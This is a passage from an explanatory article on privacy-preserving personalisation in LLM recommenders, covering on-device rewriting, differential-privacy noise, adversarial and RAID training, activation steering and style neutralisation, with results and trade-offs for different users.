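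p(draft token) / p(its own favourite token) ≥ 0.05

where both probabilities come from the small model. Otherwise it puts in its favourite and discards the rest of the draft, and the large model continues from there.

Suppose the large model drafts "You might enjoy a ramen bar". The small model, which has the café review in its input, gives "ramen" a probability of 1% and "dumpling" 40%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.025, so "dumpling" replaces "ramen". The company can see that the user may like dumplings, but it never receives the remark about her grandmother.

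Answers produced with this method scored 90% to 96% as high as those from a large model that had the full profile, but answers with no personal information already scored about 86% as high. With Qwen models, the average scores were 0.424 with no profile, 0.462 with this method and 0.492 with the full profile, so the method kept about 56% of the benefit of personalisation. With Gemma models, it kept about 43%.

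To measure privacy, Salemi and Zamani had GPT-4.2 read what the company would see and choose the user's attribute from five options. It was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 55% when it saw only the question and 100% when it had the profile. These figures combine six kinds of attribute, including location. Most of the remaining leak comes from the question. For example, a request for noodle bars in Leeds would reveal the city. A filter also blocks email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers, but it wouldn't block "Leeds" unless the user added it to a list.

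*Preserving Privacy and Utility in LLM-Based Product Recommendations* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps only the sensitive part of a shopping history on the device. A classifier labels a purchase as sensitive if it suggests a health condition. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, recommends products related to the sensitive purchases, and GPT-4o handles the rest. The researchers tested the system on Amazon customers' last 20 purchases, counting a hit if any of ten recommendations came from the same main category as the customer's next purchase.

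| What goes to GPT-4o | Hits | Sensitive purchases exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62.6% | 100% |
| Purchases the classifier labels as not sensitive | 60.6% | 22% |
| Everything outside the health and beauty categories | 52.6% | 0% |
| Nothing | 46.7% | 0% |

The classifier mostly missed mild cases. When the researchers weighted each purchase by how sensitive it was, the exposure fell to 11%. But the hit rates are a weak measure of quality. The data covered ten categories, so a list with one product from each should score a hit for every customer.

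This method doesn't address location and would be hard to extend to it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier judges each product separately, so it misses patterns such as frequent purchases of painkillers. A similar classifier for location would judge a dentist, a dry cleaner and a café separately and flag none of them, even though together they can reveal a user's home city.

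Neither method hides reviews from the site where she posted them. Both methods are more useful for a shopping or travel assistant that would otherwise send her history to another company.

### Adding noise to place histories

A procedure is differentially private if changing any one record in its input changes the probability of each possible output by at most a factor of e^ε. The designers choose ε, which is called the privacy budget. The procedure stays within this limit by adding random noise, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

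Differential privacy doesn't prevent all inferences about a person. If a model learns from other people's data that customers of Leeds dentists usually live in Leeds, it can apply that to the invented reviewer without violating differential privacy, because it would have learned the same thing if she had never posted.

Adding noise to reviews protects a user less as the reviews accumulate. Suppose a system adds noise separately to each of a user's five Leeds reviews, and an observer starts with even odds between Leeds and Bradford as her home city. The noisy reviews can raise the odds of Leeds to at most e^(5ε) to 1, where ε is the privacy parameter for each review and a smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.65 to 1, or a 62% probability. With ε = 1, it is 148 to 1, or more than 99%.

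*MRP-LLM* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added noise to Foursquare histories before GPT-3.5 used them to predict which of 100 candidate places each person would visit next. For every visit, it draws a circle with a radius of 10 to 30 kilometres around a point near the real place. It then replaces the real place with a random one inside the circle, often of the same kind. It also adds noise to records of the categories and regions a person visits, and to lists of friends.

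| City | Right first choice, no noise | Right first choice, with noise | In top ten, no noise | In top ten, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 60.0% | 56.0% | 74.5% | 65.0% |
| New York | 46.5% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| Phoenix | 62.5% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 69.0% |

These percentages all match whole numbers out of 200, so the loss in first choices may be only 8 to 14 people per city. That is surprisingly small for so much noise. At ε = 0.1, the system marks the category a person actually visited with probability 0.5, and every other category with probability 1 / (e^0.1 + 1), or about 0.475. Singapore has 398 categories, so a single visit would produce about 189 marks. The category records probably contributed little to the recommendations even before the noise was added.

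The study's research questions cover accuracy, settings and interpretability, but not whether an attacker could recover the real places. In a city the size of Leeds, a circle of 10 kilometres would usually contain many places, so a replacement could be up to 20 kilometres from the original, far enough to replace a Leeds dentist with one in Bradford. But the errors point in random directions, so averaging five of a reviewer's reviews would shrink the typical error by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5). The replacements for her Lisbon hotels would still be far from Yorkshire, and an observer would still learn roughly where she lives. The swap also doesn't meet the definition of differential privacy for distant places, because a place in Lisbon can never be replaced with one in Leeds.

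### Training the recommender to hide an attribute

Some protections change the list of numbers that a recommender learns for each user. Beigi and colleagues proposed adversarial learning for this in 2019. They trained a recommender alongside an attacker that tries to predict a private attribute from those numbers. The recommender tries to minimise

ranking error − λ × attacker's error

so it does better when its rankings are good and the attacker's guesses are bad. Gradient reversal, which Plant and colleagues tested on Trustpilot reviews, works in a similar way.

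*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues that adversarial training is unstable because each side keeps adapting to the other. It also criticises methods that add noise to a trained recommender or edit it to remove an attribute, because they can't use the original training data to repair the damage they do to the recommendations.

RAID, the method Feng and colleagues propose, makes different groups of users look alike during training. Suppose the recommender stores one number per user. Three people in Leeds have the values 1, 2 and 3, and three in Bradford have 5, 6 and 7. The method looks for values in between that require as little movement as possible, in this case 3, 4 and 5, then moves everyone in Leeds up by 2 and everyone in Bradford down by 2. Both groups now have the same values, but the order within each is unchanged, so differences in taste can survive. RAID also limits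 how much the move may harm recommendations. Feng and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods on four real datasets.

If the groups match exactly, no classifier can use a user's numbers to do better than always naming the most common group. Applying this method to home cities would be difficult, though, because it requires knowing the home cities of the users it trains on, which most review datasets don't record. It would also have to align thousands of cities, many with few users. If it succeeded, a user's numbers would no longer help the recommender choose Leeds cafés over Bradford ones. The system would have to get her location some other way, and the resulting list of Leeds cafés would reveal it again.

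### Turning off implicit personalisation

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to remove implicit personalisation by editing the activations of chat models. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues to race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and ended each one with a request for five films. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gives a direction v for each cue. They then changed the activations h while the model answered:

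new h = h − α (v · h) v

With α = 1 this removes exactly the part of h that points along v, and larger values push further the other way.

In one test on Qwen3-8B with α = 5, the edit reduced the share of films that matched a racial stereotype by 12.8 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a film in each list of five. Removing a random direction instead changed almost nothing. The edit also moved Qwen's recommendations up to nine times as far from the stereotyped lists as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse. The edit reduced general ability only slightly, with scores on a broad knowledge test falling by at most 2.8 points.

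When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, editing the model to remove one significantly reduced the matching stereotypes in only 7 of 18 cases, and it left the other kind unchanged in only 3 of those. The researchers didn't check whether a probe could still read the attribute afterwards, so the model may have kept the information but stopped using it. They tested the edits on three small models and didn't include cues to location. Making these edits requires access to the model's internals, which in a commercial service only the company has.

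### Instructions, filters and editable profiles

Instructions are the easiest protection to add. In the HUSH-Bench test described earlier, one sentence urging restraint nearly stopped four models from mentioning sensitive details. The Mistral and Qwen results suggest instructions are less effective at stopping a detail from influencing what a model recommends. The tests used different models and tasks, but the difference in effectiveness is plausible because a model can avoid a word and still choose films that fit a stereotype.

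A filter that checks the finished text has a similar weakness. Blocking "Leeds" would stop a harmless mention of a bar's city but still allow a revealing phrase such as "ten minutes from your Friday gym". A second language model could tell the two apart, but someone would have to specify which details are private and give the model access to them.

An editable profile lets the user remove a wrong guess, which noise and filters can't do, and gives a company a practical way to honour a legal right to correction. But if the reviews remain, the system may make the same guess the next time it writes the profile, unless it stores the user's correction and gives it priority. Editing helps only if the recommender responds to the profile, and the one that Mamie and van den Bergh tested barely did. Users also have to find the page, and the 240-person study suggests that many wouldn't recognise which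 harmless-looking lines reveal personal details.

### Why privacy and personalisation conflict

Recommendations often depend on location, since a noodle bar in Exeter is no good to someone in Leeds. But the system needs the location where she wants to eat, which may not be where she lives. She could type a city with each request or share her phone's location for that one search. When she is in Lisbon, either would work better than a stored home city, and the company wouldn't have to infer or keep anything. Both take a little more effort each time, and sharing her phone's location discloses more than naming a city. Suggestions that arrive without a request, such as a home feed, would still need her approximate location.

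The conflict over writing style is harder to avoid, because a model that drafts reviews in someone's voice needs examples of that voice, and style can identify an author. Counts of letter pairs alone were enough to match prolific Yelp reviewers to their accounts. *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) measured what users lose when a system hides their style. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the histories of 250 Twitter users in formal prose, without slang, cultural references or personal details. A second model checked the results and sent some back for another attempt. Claude then paraphrased a tweet for each user, once with the original history and once with the rewritten one.

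Two AI judges compared each paraphrase with the human-written reference and chose the one that better suited the user. With the original history, they preferred Claude's version 49.7% of the time, so the two were about equally convincing. With the neutral history, they preferred Claude's version 13.0% of the time. The judges found that the neutral histories kept their meaning in 94.8% of cases, so most of the drop in preference probably came from style.

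The neutral histories were less private than they sound. Slang fell from 99% of profiles to none, but details of personal life fell only from 82% to 48%. The procedure therefore removed nearly all of the style that makes a draft sound like its author, but left remarks that reveal a family or a routine in about half of the profiles. These percentages count warning signs and don't show whether anyone could still identify the reviewers. Removing personal details while keeping the style might be a better compromise for drafted reviews, although someone could still use the style to match a review to its author.

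### Who may lose most

Little direct evidence exists on which users lose most from these protections, but the designs suggest who they might be. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' system, the number of recommendations that come from the small model depends on the share of a user's purchases that are sensitive. Someone with 12 health-related purchases out of 20 would get 6 of their 10 recommendations from the small model. Used alone, that model scored 46.7%, against 62.6% for GPT-4o with the full history. People with a chronic illness, who may have the most to hide, would therefore get the worst recommendations.

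Converting everyone's writing to formal prose changes little for people who already write that way. It would remove more from the writing of people who use dialect or slang, or mix two languages. Hiding a protected attribute could also give worse recommendations to people whose choices depend on it. If a system successfully hides religion, it may stop suggesting halal restaurants to someone who has only ever reviewed halal restaurants. Letting people state such needs directly, as with location, may solve this, but it puts the greatest burden on those with the most reason to keep them private.

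Adapting to a guessed attribute sometimes protects the user. Yan and colleagues, who edited the model's activations, point out that a child may benefit from age-appropriate recommendations, and that suppressing the age signal could remove these along with the stereotypes.
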